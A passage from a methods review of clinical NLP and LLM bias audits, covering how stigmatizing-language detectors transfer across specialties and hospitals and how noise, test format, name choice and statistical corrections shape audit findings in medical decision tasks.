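The remaining asymmetry is also weaker evidence than it appears for Landi and colleagues' view that training on a mixture of specialties helps a detector generalize. The MIMIC-IV detector scored only 0.803 on its own dataset, so its score had less room to drop. The columns compare the two detectors on the same passages, and there the asymmetry reverses. The detector trained on the other dataset scored 0.24 lower on obstetric passages and 0.14 lower on MIMIC-IV passages. The 0.14 gap may be much smaller or larger, because the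 interval for the MIMIC-IV detector's score on its own dataset is so wide.

The MIMIC-IV passages seem to be harder for any model. Llama 3.3, prompted with the word to judge but given no examples from either dataset, scored 0.78 on obstetric passages and 0.60 on MIMIC-IV ones. It had no obstetric training, so the 0.18 difference must come from the passages or their labels. GatorTron's score fell by 0.30, so very roughly, more than half of that fall may reflect a harder test. After fine-tuning on MIMIC-IV, one version of Med42, a medical model, scored only 0.56 on MIMIC-IV passages but 0.82 on obstetric ones.

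The difference in sampling is a likely reason. In the random obstetric sample, one term supplied 127 passages while half of the terms that appeared supplied five or fewer, so a detector could do well by classifying a few common terms correctly. In the MIMIC-IV sample, every term counted equally, and 65 of the 275 passages contained one of the 13 terms absent from the obstetric data.

The sampling also affects the mix of labels, because when researchers draw five passages for every term, the share labelled stigmatizing depends heavily on how many harsh terms are on the list. Clinicians labelled 27% of the MIMIC-IV passages stigmatizing, against 19% of the obstetric ones. Landi and colleagues attribute this gap to differences between specialties, but the sampling may also contribute to it.

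Their analysis of individual errors is better evidence that words change meaning between specialties. In the obstetric passages, "angry" was always stigmatizing and "believes" was always neutral, but in MIMIC-IV "angry" was sometimes neutral and "believes" was sometimes stigmatizing. The detector often misclassified these unfamiliar uses. Many of its other errors came from psychiatric evaluations. GatorTron's pretraining data included MIMIC notes, so the hospital's general writing style is less likely to explain the errors. But five passages per term are too few to show how common these changes in meaning are.

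### Separating specialty from hospital

Landi and colleagues conclude that the variety of specialties matters more than differences between institutions. Their experiment can't establish this, because the specialty, the hospital, the sampling method and the mix of labels all changed together. They acknowledge that they would need several specialties from the same health system to find the source of the loss.

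A crossed design would supply them. Suppose researchers collect notes from obstetrics, emergency medicine, psychiatry and surgery at each of three hospitals, which gives 12 sets of notes. They draw 500 passages from each set by the same rule, have the same annotators label them without knowing their origin, and fine-tune one detector per set. They then test every detector on every set and calculate:

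Transfer loss = score of the target set's own detector − score of the outside detector, both on the target set

Subtracting a transferred detector's score from the local detector's score keeps a hard set of passages from counting against the transferred one. Of the transfers, 24 change only the hospital, 36 change only the specialty, and 72 change both. If the average loss is 0.03 for a new hospital and 0.15 for a new specialty, Landi and colleagues are right. The transfers that change both would show whether the losses add up or compound. A second round of labelling, with the specialty revealed, would measure how labellers' judgements shift. Labelling the 6,000 passages the design needs would be a lot of work, but researchers have already labelled more for a single study.

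The analysis also has to account for how common stigmatizing language is in each set of notes. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested small Llama models, without fine-tuning, on 3,643 notes from one hospital. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and settings, accuracy was 69.4% on emergency providers' notes and 55.8% on plans of care. The models recognized similar shares of the stigmatizing notes (39% and 35%) and of the harmless ones (84% and 87%) in both types, so the gap in accuracy probably comes mostly from a difference in how common stigmatizing language was.

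The difference comes from the mix. About 67% of the emergency notes were harmless, compared with 40% of the plans of care, and the models were much better at recognizing harmless notes. With the emergency notes' mix, accuracy on the plans of care would have been about 70%:

0.67 × 0.87 + 0.33 × 0.35 = 0.70

So these results give almost no evidence that the models understood one type of note better than the other.

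### A detector that did as well at another hospital

Researchers often test a detector only on notes from its original dataset. In *Automated detection of stigmatizing language in Electronic Health Records*, Xue, Rahman and colleagues (2026) adapted a model in stages, first on hate speech and clinical text and then on stigmatizing notes, and reached 89.8% accuracy. Because 72.7% of the notes in their collection were stigmatizing, a tool that flagged every note would have been right almost three quarters of the time. The test notes also came from the same collection as the training notes, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere.

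Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, did test their model on notes from another health system, and their result seems to contradict Landi and colleagues. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to find stigmatizing language about addiction in intensive care notes from MIMIC-III. It was 97.2% accurate on held-out notes from the same hospital and 97.9% accurate on notes from the University of Wisconsin's health system.

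Differences between the studies could explain this. Both of Sethi and colleagues' datasets came from intensive care, so the specialty never changed. The task also involved terms whose meanings shift less. The most common included "alcohol abuse" and "polysubstance abuse", which addiction guidelines discourage in any context, whereas the meanings of "difficult" and "angry" depend much more on the rest of the sentence.

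The labels were more uniform too. At both hospitals the researchers searched for terms based on guidance from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, then applied the same rules to decide whether each use was stigmatizing. For example, they didn't count a term if the clinician was quoting the patient. An addiction specialist reviewed the cases the rules didn't settle.

The sampling may matter most. Sethi and colleagues balanced the MIMIC-III data by adding notes that contained none of the listed terms, and these made up about 89% of the harmless notes. By their counts, flagging every note with a listed term would therefore be right about 95% of the time. Their keyword search did much worse, with a macro F1 of 0.68, perhaps because it looked up one word at a time and the most common terms are mostly phrases. But every passage in Landi and colleagues' data contained a listed term, so spotting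 a term could not separate harmless passages from the rest.

Sethi and colleagues ran a harder test at their home institution, using only notes that contained a listed term. The fine-tuned model's macro F1 fell from 0.970 on the full test set to 0.896 on these notes. They did not run an equivalent test on the Wisconsin notes. The balanced Wisconsin sample also seems to have been easier than the home test, since the same keyword search scored 0.85 on it.

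The model's macro F1 was 0.759 on all 288,130 Wisconsin notes, of which the researchers labelled only 0.72% stigmatizing. Together with the accuracy on the balanced sample, this implies that only about 36% of its flags were right. Most flags were wrong because stigmatizing notes were so rare. When nearly every note is harmless, even a false positive rate of just over 1% produces thousands of wrong flags.

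The two studies are therefore compatible. A detector can perform almost as well at a new hospital when the specialty, the terms and the labelling rules stay the same. This is some evidence that a change of hospital is not the main problem, but it does not show how much performance drops when the specialty changes.

### Training on several specialties at once

*Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records* (Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, suggests that broad training data can prevent much of the loss. The researchers labelled 5,201 passages from five specialties at Johns Hopkins and 5,043 from MIMIC-IV. They split the task into three judgements: whether the writer doubted the patient or called the patient obstinate, whether the patient followed medical advice, and whether a description of the patient's behavior was negative, neutral or positive.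 They fine-tuned ClinicalBERT on each dataset and tested each version on both. The table shows macro F1.

| Judgement | Hopkins passages: local detector, outside detector | MIMIC-IV passages: local detector, outside detector |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt or obstinacy | 0.89, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.70 |
| Following advice | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.92, 0.86 |
| Description of behavior | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.81 |

The outside detector did worse in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.08. These losses were statistically significant but much smaller than the 0.14 and 0.24 in the obstetric experiment. Harrigian and colleagues had about eight times as many labelled passages, and both of their datasets mixed specialties. Either difference could explain the smaller losses. Uneven sampling is less likely to explain them, because their MIMIC-IV sample was also spread much more evenly across terms than their Hopkins sample.

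The researchers also measured how much the surrounding text matters. Always guessing a term's most common label gave a macro F1 of 0.55 to 0.83, depending on the judgement and dataset. A simple model given only the surrounding words scored 0.55 to 0.74. ClinicalBERT, which used both the term and the surrounding words, scored 0.78 to 0.93. The researchers compare the task to working out the intended sense of an ambiguous word. A detector that relies too heavily on the usual sense will fail where another sense is more common.

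Many of the transfer errors fit this description, but others had more specific causes. Intensive care patients often cannot speak for themselves, so their notes contain more about relatives, and the Hopkins detector misclassified descriptions of relatives as descriptions of patients. It also performed poorly on psychiatric notes in which patients described their own behavior. Landi and colleagues also found problems with psychiatric notes, though both findings come from the same Boston hospital.

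These are mostly changes in how words are used, which a detector could handle if it learned to identify who is speaking and about whom. The evidence therefore supports testing in each specialty more strongly than building a separate detector for each one. If a test in one specialty reveals a problem, fixing it may take little labelled data. The prompted model that Chen and colleagues tested needed only 32 labelled examples to perform nearly as well as a fine-tuned one, although those examples came from the same dataset as the test.

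### How a specialty's errors can look like racial bias

A detector's errors in one specialty can look like clinicians' bias against the patients treated there, as with "control" in notes about diabetes. In the Hopkins data, 95% of the pediatric sample came from Black patients. Suppose clinicians write stigmatizing language in 10% of passages in both pediatrics and surgery, and a detector finds 90% of it in each. If its false positive rate is 20% in pediatrics and 5% in surgery, it will flag 27% of pediatric passages and 13.5% of surgical ones. An auditor who pooled the two departments could conclude that clinicians stigmatize Black patients more, even though the difference comes entirely from the detector's false positives.

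Harrigian and colleagues found little sign that the terms had different meanings when used about different patient groups. They tried to predict each patient's race and sex from ClinicalBERT's numerical representation of the term in context. After they removed gendered words such as "she" and "husband", the predictions were generally no better than those based on the term, its label and the specialty. If that holds more widely, an auditor who sees different flag rates for two groups should check whether specialty explains the difference before assuming that clinicians use the words differently.

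Comparisons between professions have the same weakness. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (Walker, Love and colleagues, 2025) ran detectors on MIMIC-III and found 2.25 times as many stigmatizing labels per chart from social workers as from physicians. For words that cast doubt on a patient's account, such as "claims" or "insists", the ratio was 5.27. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, a study of 93,107 notes from a large public health system, also found stigmatizing terms concentrated in the notes of social workers, counselors and psychologists.

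Social workers may well use more demeaning language, but they also write more about addiction, family conflict and disputed events, where the listed words have more legitimate uses. The safety-net study acknowledges that a word search is poor at distinguishing "substance abuse" from "domestic abuse". Walker and colleagues' detector of stigmatizing labels was 81% accurate overall on its annotated sample, which doesn't show whether it was equally accurate for each profession. Checking a few hundred flagged and unflagged passages from social workers and from physicians would help show whether social workers' language is more demeaning.

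### Word lists with little in common

Someone first has to decide which words a detector should look for. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared four published lists of stigmatizing terms, after removing some positive and diabetes-specific terms. Together the lists contained 321 different terms, of which only 45 appeared on more than one list and only three appeared on all four: "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent".

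The count probably understates the agreement between the lists, because it treats forms such as "nonadherent" and "nonadherence" as separate terms. The lists also had different purposes, since one came from guidance on talking to people with diabetes and another from a study of hospital admission notes. Even so, two auditors who chose different lists could retrieve largely different passages from the same records.

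Using the same database also doesn't guarantee comparable results. Harrigian and colleagues' annotators labelled 64% of their MIMIC-IV passages as stigmatizing, while Landi and colleagues' annotators labelled 27% of theirs that way. Both teams took their passages from discharge summaries at the same hospital, so most of the gap must come from the choice of terms, the sampling and the labelling rules.

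Combining lists finds more candidates but also more harmless matches. Zhou and colleagues checked AI-drafted notes against a list that an earlier study had made by merging existing ones, and it included harmless entries such as "non-alcoholic". Even a long list misses some kinds of stigma. Huang and colleagues, for instance, count unnecessary social or economic details as a way of maligning a patient, and whether a detail is necessary can depend on the specialty. Unstable housing matters when planning a patient's discharge but is of little use to a radiologist reading a wrist X-ray.

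Similarity search is one way to find passages that a word list would miss. Software represents passages as numbers and retrieves those closest to known examples, even if they share no words. *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2026) explores this approach in obstetric notes. Someone still has to choose the examples, so the method can carry over that person's judgement.

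### Clinicians' and patients' judgements

Clinicians supplied all the labels in the obstetric experiment, and Landi and colleagues acknowledge that patients may read the same words differently. A doctor may write "poor historian" as routine shorthand, and the patient may take it as an insult. This difference matters more now that American patients have a legal right to read their notes online.

Researchers have seldom asked patients what counts as stigmatizing. Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, reviewed nine studies, of which three drew their definitions partly from interviews with clinicians and one from interviews with patients. They also describe a survey in which Leonor Fernández and colleagues asked 22,959 patients about their outpatient notes. About 10% had felt judged, offended or both. The patients complained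 of labels and disrespect, which a detector might catch, but also of errors and surprises. For example, a note that wrongly says a patient drinks heavily may offend the patient without containing any loaded words.

A detector's measured performance can depend as much on who labels the passages as on which specialty they come from. Suppose clinicians find 20 stigmatizing passages in a sample of 100, and patients object to those 20 and 15 others. A detector that flags 18 of the clinicians' 20 and nothing else has a recall of 90% against the clinicians' labels and 51% against the patients'. To measure the real gap, researchers would need both groups to label the same passages, preferably from several specialties, since patients' expectations may differ between a cancer clinic and an emergency department.

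*Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care*, a 2025 research plan, proposes interviewing both nurses and patients about which terms to avoid in home care, then refining the resulting list with notes from several regions of the United States. The researchers would then compare detectors with human labels. If patients do not help with the labelling, the detectors could score well while still missing language that patients find demeaning.

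## How much of a measured difference is noise or a product of the test

Language models sometimes change their answers when the input stays the same, so some of the flips in a counterfactual audit would have happened anyway. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the flip rate on identical inputs the instability floor, and argues that nobody can interpret an audit's flip rate without knowing it.

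### The same case, ten times

The researchers measured the noise floor with an agent, a language model that takes a series of actions. For each of sixteen invented patients, the agent set a triage level, ordered tests, read the results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed medication and wrote up the visit. They ran every case ten times with the same wording and recorded six yes-or-no decisions each time. Ten runs make 45 pairs per case, so sixteen cases with six decisions each gave 4,320 pairs of decisions to compare.

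The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 374 of those pairs, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled substances, possibly because the researchers gave the model no criteria for the controlled-substance decision. The model gave the same answer every time in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all of the disagreement came from the other 21.

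The researchers then tested five more models on the same cases, and a seventh (gpt-oss-20b) only to see what temperature does.

| Model | Disagreement at default settings | Disagreement at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 23.7% | 2.7% |
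| gpt-oss-20b | 10.0% | 2.4% |

Of the original six models, the two smallest had the lowest floor (Qwen3) and the highest (Phi-3 mini), so an auditor can't guess a model's floor from its size.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely option, removed most but not all of the disagreement. The model gpt-oss-20b ran on a shared server, where the probabilities can vary slightly depending on what other requests the server is processing. An audit at temperature 0 also tests the wrong behavior if the hospital uses a higher setting. If a description raises the chance of escalation from 49% to 51%, the decision flips every time at temperature 0, although the change would affect about two patients in 100 at the hospital's setting. An audit at temperature 0 would miss a rise from 60% to 90%, which would affect about 30 patients in 100 at the hospital's setting.

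Another remedy is to ask the model five times and take the majority answer. This reduced the main model's disagreement from 8.7% to 5.3%, a 39% cut (interval 18% to 64%). Voting gives a stable answer within a few votes when the model strongly favors one option, but it helps little when the model is split close to 50:50.

Few audits have properly measured how much a model's answers vary when the same cases are rerun. EQUITRIAGE reran 500 cases, but on only one of its five models. The *Nature Medicine* study led by Omar reran 100 cases five times and, as Bellibatlu and colleagues note, found no significant difference between the runs. Individual answers could still have changed between runs, because the overall rates stay the same if equal numbers of answers flip in each direction.

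### Why a flip rate hides small effects

It might seem that an auditor could subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the remainder bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. Suppose a model escalates a patient with probability p under one description and q under another, and each answer is an independent draw. The two answers differ if the model escalates the first version and not the second, or the reverse:

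Flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the auditor runs the first version twice, the answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For the second version it is 2q(1 − q). The average of these two floors is:

Mean floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the mean floor from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², so:

Flip rate = mean floor + (q − p)²

Changing the description raises the flip rate above the average noise floor by only the square of the difference in escalation rates. Suppose a model escalates a patient 50% of the time under one description and 60% under the other. The two floors, which are the flip rates when the same description is repeated, are 0.50 and 0.48, with a mean of 0.49. The flip rate between descriptions is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. A shift that would change the care of one patient in ten therefore raises the flip rate by only one percentage point.

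Auditors often measure the floor for only one of the two descriptions, which can make the result even more misleading. If the probabilities are 0.6 for the first description and 0.7 for the second, the floor for the first is 0.48 and the flip rate is 0.46. The model's answer then appears to change less often when the description changes than when it stays the same. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair.

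### Counting flips by direction

The direction of the flips shows an effect that their total number doesn't. In 1,000 cases where the model escalates the first version with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.6, it would escalate only the second in about 300 cases and only the first in about 200. If the description made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The exact McNemar test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the one observed would then occur by chance, which for 300 against 200 is about once in 100,000.

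The test uses only the pairs that flipped, and it needs no separate measurement of the floor because random flips are equally likely in either direction. One answer per version is enough if the cases are independent, but the test needs many cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a description that raised the probability of an action by up to 10 percentage points in every case. The test almost never detected the effect with 16 cases, but detected it in 15% of simulated audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300.

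The test also misses effects that cancel out across cases. When the description raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected an effect in only 5% of audits with 300 cases. Finding these effects requires running each version of each case many times.

### Comparing with a harmless edit

Rerunning an identical prompt measures only the randomness in the model's output. A model may also change its answer after any rewording, even one that keeps the meaning. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the effect of changing the patient's gender with the effect of such a paraphrase. On 919 medical exam questions, changing the gender altered 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence altered 14.1%.

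They also reanalyzed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. After accounting for paraphrasing, they found that only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still find bias where it exists. It detected a clear directional effect of gender when the task was to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

The near tie between 14.9% and 14.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the flip rate rises only with the square of the shift in probability. If changing the patient's gender shifted the probability of an answer by 9 percentage points in every case, the flip rate would rise by only about 0.8 points. Yang and colleagues recommend instead comparing the model's probabilities for each answer, which can reveal a shift too small to change the final choice, and using a signed regression to find the shift's direction.

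Raw rates of change are even harder to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding a short demographic description to the start of a medical question changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%), and more than 60% for some versions of one model, OpenBioLLM. Each comparison was with a question that had no such description, so these rates combine the effects of the patient's group, of adding any words at all, and of the model's own instability.

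### An audit of pain treatment

Young and Matthews, who also produced EQUITRIAGE, took several of these precautions in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* American clinicians have long given less pain treatment to Black and Hispanic patients than to white ones, so a model trained on their records might do the same. The audit used six cases that Young and Matthews drafted with a language model and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study, Q-Pain. Each case appeared with eight patients, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The text either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them with a name, though pronouns always revealed the patient's sex in the Q-Pain cases. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

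Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model with particular settings, and compared each patient with a white man who had the same case. That produced 1,386 comparisons. Testing so many at the usual threshold of 0.05 could yield about 69 false positives even if no difference were real, so the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. This ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the k smallest if the kth is no larger than:

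0.05 × k / 1,386

The correction limits the expected share of accepted findings that are false. Of the 1,386 comparisons, 25 had p-values below 0.05, and none survived.

Of the 1,386 comparisons, 672 drew on only six cases and could not have passed the correction for multiple comparisons. Repeated answers to one case aren't independent evidence, so Young and Matthews treated each case as a single observation. With six cases, the most extreme possible result is that all six lean the same way, which happens by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. Leaving these comparisons out would not have changed the conclusion, because the smallest p-value among the rest was about 0.0007, still too large to pass.

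The researchers also tested for differences within each configuration, using the Holm correction. With seven comparisons, this correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on, which keeps the chance of even one false positive in the set below 5%. Six differences passed, all favoring Black patients. Three models rated Black patients' pain up to 0.17 points higher than the white man's. When it reasoned first, one of these models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also offered Black patients an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than it offered the white man one.

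These six could be chance findings. The Q-Pain cases involved 102 sets of seven comparisons. If no difference were real, up to about five sets would contain a false positive, and five sets did contain a significant difference. The consistent direction of the six is a reason to take them more seriously. But several of the comparisons use the same answers about the white man, and models trained on similar text may behave alike, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent results would be.

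### Ruling out a difference

When an audit finds no statistically significant difference, there may be no real difference, or the audit may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and tests the hypothesis that the real difference is at least that large. The auditor declares equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 10 percentage points, an interval from −3 to +6 passes, but one from −4 to +12 fails even though it includes zero.

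Young and Matthews set a margin of one point for pain ratings, half the smallest change that matters to patients with chronic pain. The ratings were equivalent within that margin in all 574 comparisons. One point is a wide margin for a bias test, but the ratings were also equivalent within a quarter of a point in 237 of the 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases.

The results for opioids are less conclusive. On the Q-Pain cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were equivalent within 10 percentage points, and 170 were equivalent within 5. On the six other cases, an initial test of four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points. Disparities in human care can be smaller than that. In one cited emergency department study, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain received an opioid.

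Some of the equivalence may also come from questions that left little room for a model's answers to differ between patients. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered anyone else more. One small model, Llama 3.2, gave each of the six cases a fixed pain rating whoever the patient was. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. The researchers removed that rating from the cases because a copied number can't reveal bias.

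A related figure, the minimum detectable effect, shows what size of difference an audit was capable of finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual threshold, it is:

Minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × standard error

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. If the standard error is 3 percentage points, the audit would probably miss any difference much below 8.4 points. Auditors can use an equivalence test to find out which differences the results rule out, since a minimum detectable effect describes only the test's sensitivity.

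A null result is easy to overstate. *Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology* (Nantakeeratipat, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15 gum disease cases, each with 42 patient descriptions. No effect of ethnicity, age, gender, income or access to care was statistically significant after correction, and the paper concludes that both models "maintain sociodemographic neutrality". But it reports no equivalence test, and only five of the cases were ambiguous, so each ethnic group had just 35 answers per model on the cases most likely to expose bias. The paper attributes the models' mistakes to "diagnostic boundary instability", though it doesn't describe rerunning any case to measure instability. It also describes patterns by access to care as troubling, which is hard to reconcile with a finding of neutrality.

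A very large audit has the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Saravi and colleagues collected 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, so even very small effects remained significant after the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A hospital therefore can't judge from statistical significance alone whether a difference matters.

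### When the format decides the answer

Rerunning a case can't expose an arbitrary rule that a model follows every time. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation*, asked three models to choose which of two nurses, a man and a woman with identical qualifications, should make home visits. For 16 ordinary tasks, such as drawing blood or teaching breathing exercises, the models chose "Candidate A" in all 288 answers. In 285 of those answers, the model had given both nurses the same suitability score.

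The models always chose Candidate A, regardless of who the nurses were. The man was Candidate A in half of the prompts, so men got exactly 50% of the jobs. An auditor who looked only at that figure would think the process was fair. An auditor who always listed the man first would have found complete discrimination against women. Repeating the prompts wouldn't have helped either auditor, because the answers never varied.

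The experiment doesn't show why Candidate A always won. That nurse came first in the prompt and in the scoring instructions, was labeled "A", and was the choice in the sample answer. The models also had to pick one nurse and couldn't call the nurses equal.

For six kinds of intimate care, such as changing a urinary catheter, the researchers also varied the patient's gender. Changing the patient from a woman to a man switched the choice from the female nurse to the male one in 57 of 108 matched pairs, and never the other way. The exact McNemar test gives a very small p-value for this split, but it assumes the switches are independent. They came from only six tasks, each repeated three times per model with mostly identical answers, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. Still, the effect appeared in all three models and is too one-sided to dismiss as noise. It is not necessarily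 unfair, since many patients might prefer a nurse of their own gender for such care, but the models had no information about what these patients wanted.

Measured bias can also depend on whether a model rates or ranks people. In a study of charitable aid, the same models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalized some when they ranked them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models and changing only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the study detected no reversal in any of the three areas.

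To check whether their test could have missed a real disparity, the researchers added known disparities to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a disparity of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For hiring, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but a penalty that large remains possible for triage, the area closest to patient care.

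Being listed first moved applicants up 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings when both are put on the same scale. But the difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title.

The experiment also shows how a side-by-side test can fail. The models ranked four applications equal every time when only the names differed, but also when only a hobby or a neighborhood differed, so the ties aren't evidence about race in particular. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore drew their conclusions about rankings from applications whose differences in quality hid the comparison. Unlike Li and colleagues, they allowed ties, which may explain why their models didn't simply choose whoever was listed first.

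A side test almost produced a false finding. The Black and white names in the subset tested had come with different applications, and Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points when the wording of the instructions changed. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

### One name for a whole group

An audit that uses one name for each group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. In the pain audit, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Young and Matthews had used two names for white men, and most of the gap came from one of them. The other seven groups scored 0.133 points higher than "Greg Baker" but only 0.010 points higher than "Todd Walsh". If they had used only "Greg Baker", they could have reported a general bias against white men. They didn't formally test the difference between the two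 names, so that difference could also be due to chance.

Names also suggest a person's age, class and region, and other cues for race have their own associations. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four cues in 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts gave the user's name, stated the user's race and gender, included earlier conversations with real users, or used African American Vernacular English. The researchers measured how much each cue changed the model's answer to each question, compared with its answer without any cue, and then correlated these changes across cues.

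The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and white users with the same cue, but only about 0.66 between different cues for users of the same race. The choice of cue therefore mattered more than the race it conveyed. The estimated gap between Black and white users changed in size with the cue and sometimes reversed. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise found that different cues produced different disparities, and that explicit cues had stronger effects than subtle ones. The stronger effect of explicit cues fits the pain audit, where every difference that remained significant after the Holm correction came from cases that stated the patient's race.

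Using many names reduces the risk that one unusual name determines the result. Tonneau and colleagues drew 50 names per group from each of three published lists, and the shifts for the three lists correlated at about 0.99. But shifts for Black and white names were just as similar to each other, so most of the agreement may come from the sentence that introduced the name. The high correlation is therefore not evidence that the lists capture race well.

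### Why audits disagree

Noise and faulty tests explain some of the conflict between audits. A model can have a high flip rate with little or no average bias, so an audit that counts flips and one that compares average ratings can reach opposite conclusions about it. A small audit may miss a difference that a large one finds. An audit that relies on a single name or always lists one group first can produce a false difference or hide a real one.

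Newer models may also be less biased, at least for some tasks. The original Q-Pain study, in 2021, found racial and gender differences in how GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain, while the current models in the pain audit showed almost none. Young and Matthews suggest, without having tested it, that developers have trained models to take care when a prompt mentions race. A change of method could also explain part of the difference. When Yang and colleagues repeated the Q-Pain experiment, they found five significant demographic effects, and for four of them a harmless edit produced a matching significant effect.

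Progress on one task doesn't guarantee progress on another. The two reasoning models in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* generated patients whose racial mix was wrong for all 18 conditions, and the errors remained statistically significant after correction. Both models were newer than GPT-4, which had also generated stereotyped patients in an earlier study.

The size of a measured difference seems to depend most on the kind of decision. Differences among the six pain cases accounted for 86% to 100% of the variation in the first four models' pain ratings, so race and sex could explain little of it. Referring a patient for a mental health assessment is more discretionary, and audits keep finding differences between groups in those referrals. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* analyzed 136,000 answers from ten models about patients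 with digestive complaints. After correction, the odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 63% higher for Black unhoused patients than for the comparison group, 49% higher for low-income patients and 50% higher for Black transgender women. Noise is a poor explanation because random changes in the answers would not consistently favor one direction. But as with other social labels, a higher rate isn't necessarily a mistake.

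McCalla and colleagues found racial gaps in the diagnosis of ambiguous eating disorders that were far too large for instability to explain, while Nantakeeratipat found no significant gap in ambiguous gum disease. Models may stereotype more when diagnosing psychiatric conditions than when interpreting dental measurements, but the dental audit was too small to settle the question.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the clearest bias against women in EQUITRIAGE, but in the pain audit DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed no significant difference between white women and white men. The later model may be fairer, or rating pain may be less prone to bias than setting a triage level. Testing both models on both sets of cases would help distinguish these explanations.

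## False alarms that cost clinicians' trust and misses that leave patients harmed

Once an auditor has shown that a model's errors are real, someone has to decide whether false alarms or missed cases matter more, because reducing false alarms usually means missing more cases. Landi and colleagues note that when a model is used to detect stigmatizing language, false alarms can undermine clinicians' trust and misses can allow harm to patients to continue.

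Some people argue that false alarms should be kept rare, because clinicians who find most warnings wrong will stop reading them, and then even the correct warnings won't protect patients. Others would accept many false alarms, because each may take a clinician only a few seconds, while misses often affect patients the health system already serves badly. In *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, for example, stigmatizing terms were most common in notes about patients who were homeless, had several illnesses or had an addiction.

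### Choosing a cutoff

Let p be the probability that a passage is stigmatizing, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the passage has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore better when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10%. (The earlier rule for headache patients, C/L, also counted the cost of the visit for patients who needed it. The two rules give almost the same answer when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.)

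The rule works only if p is a real probability, and a detector's score often isn't. Developers commonly train detectors on equal numbers of stigmatizing and harmless passages. Suppose such a detector gives a passage a score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, but only 2% of passages in the hospital are stigmatizing. If both kinds of passage otherwise resemble the training examples, the correct odds are:

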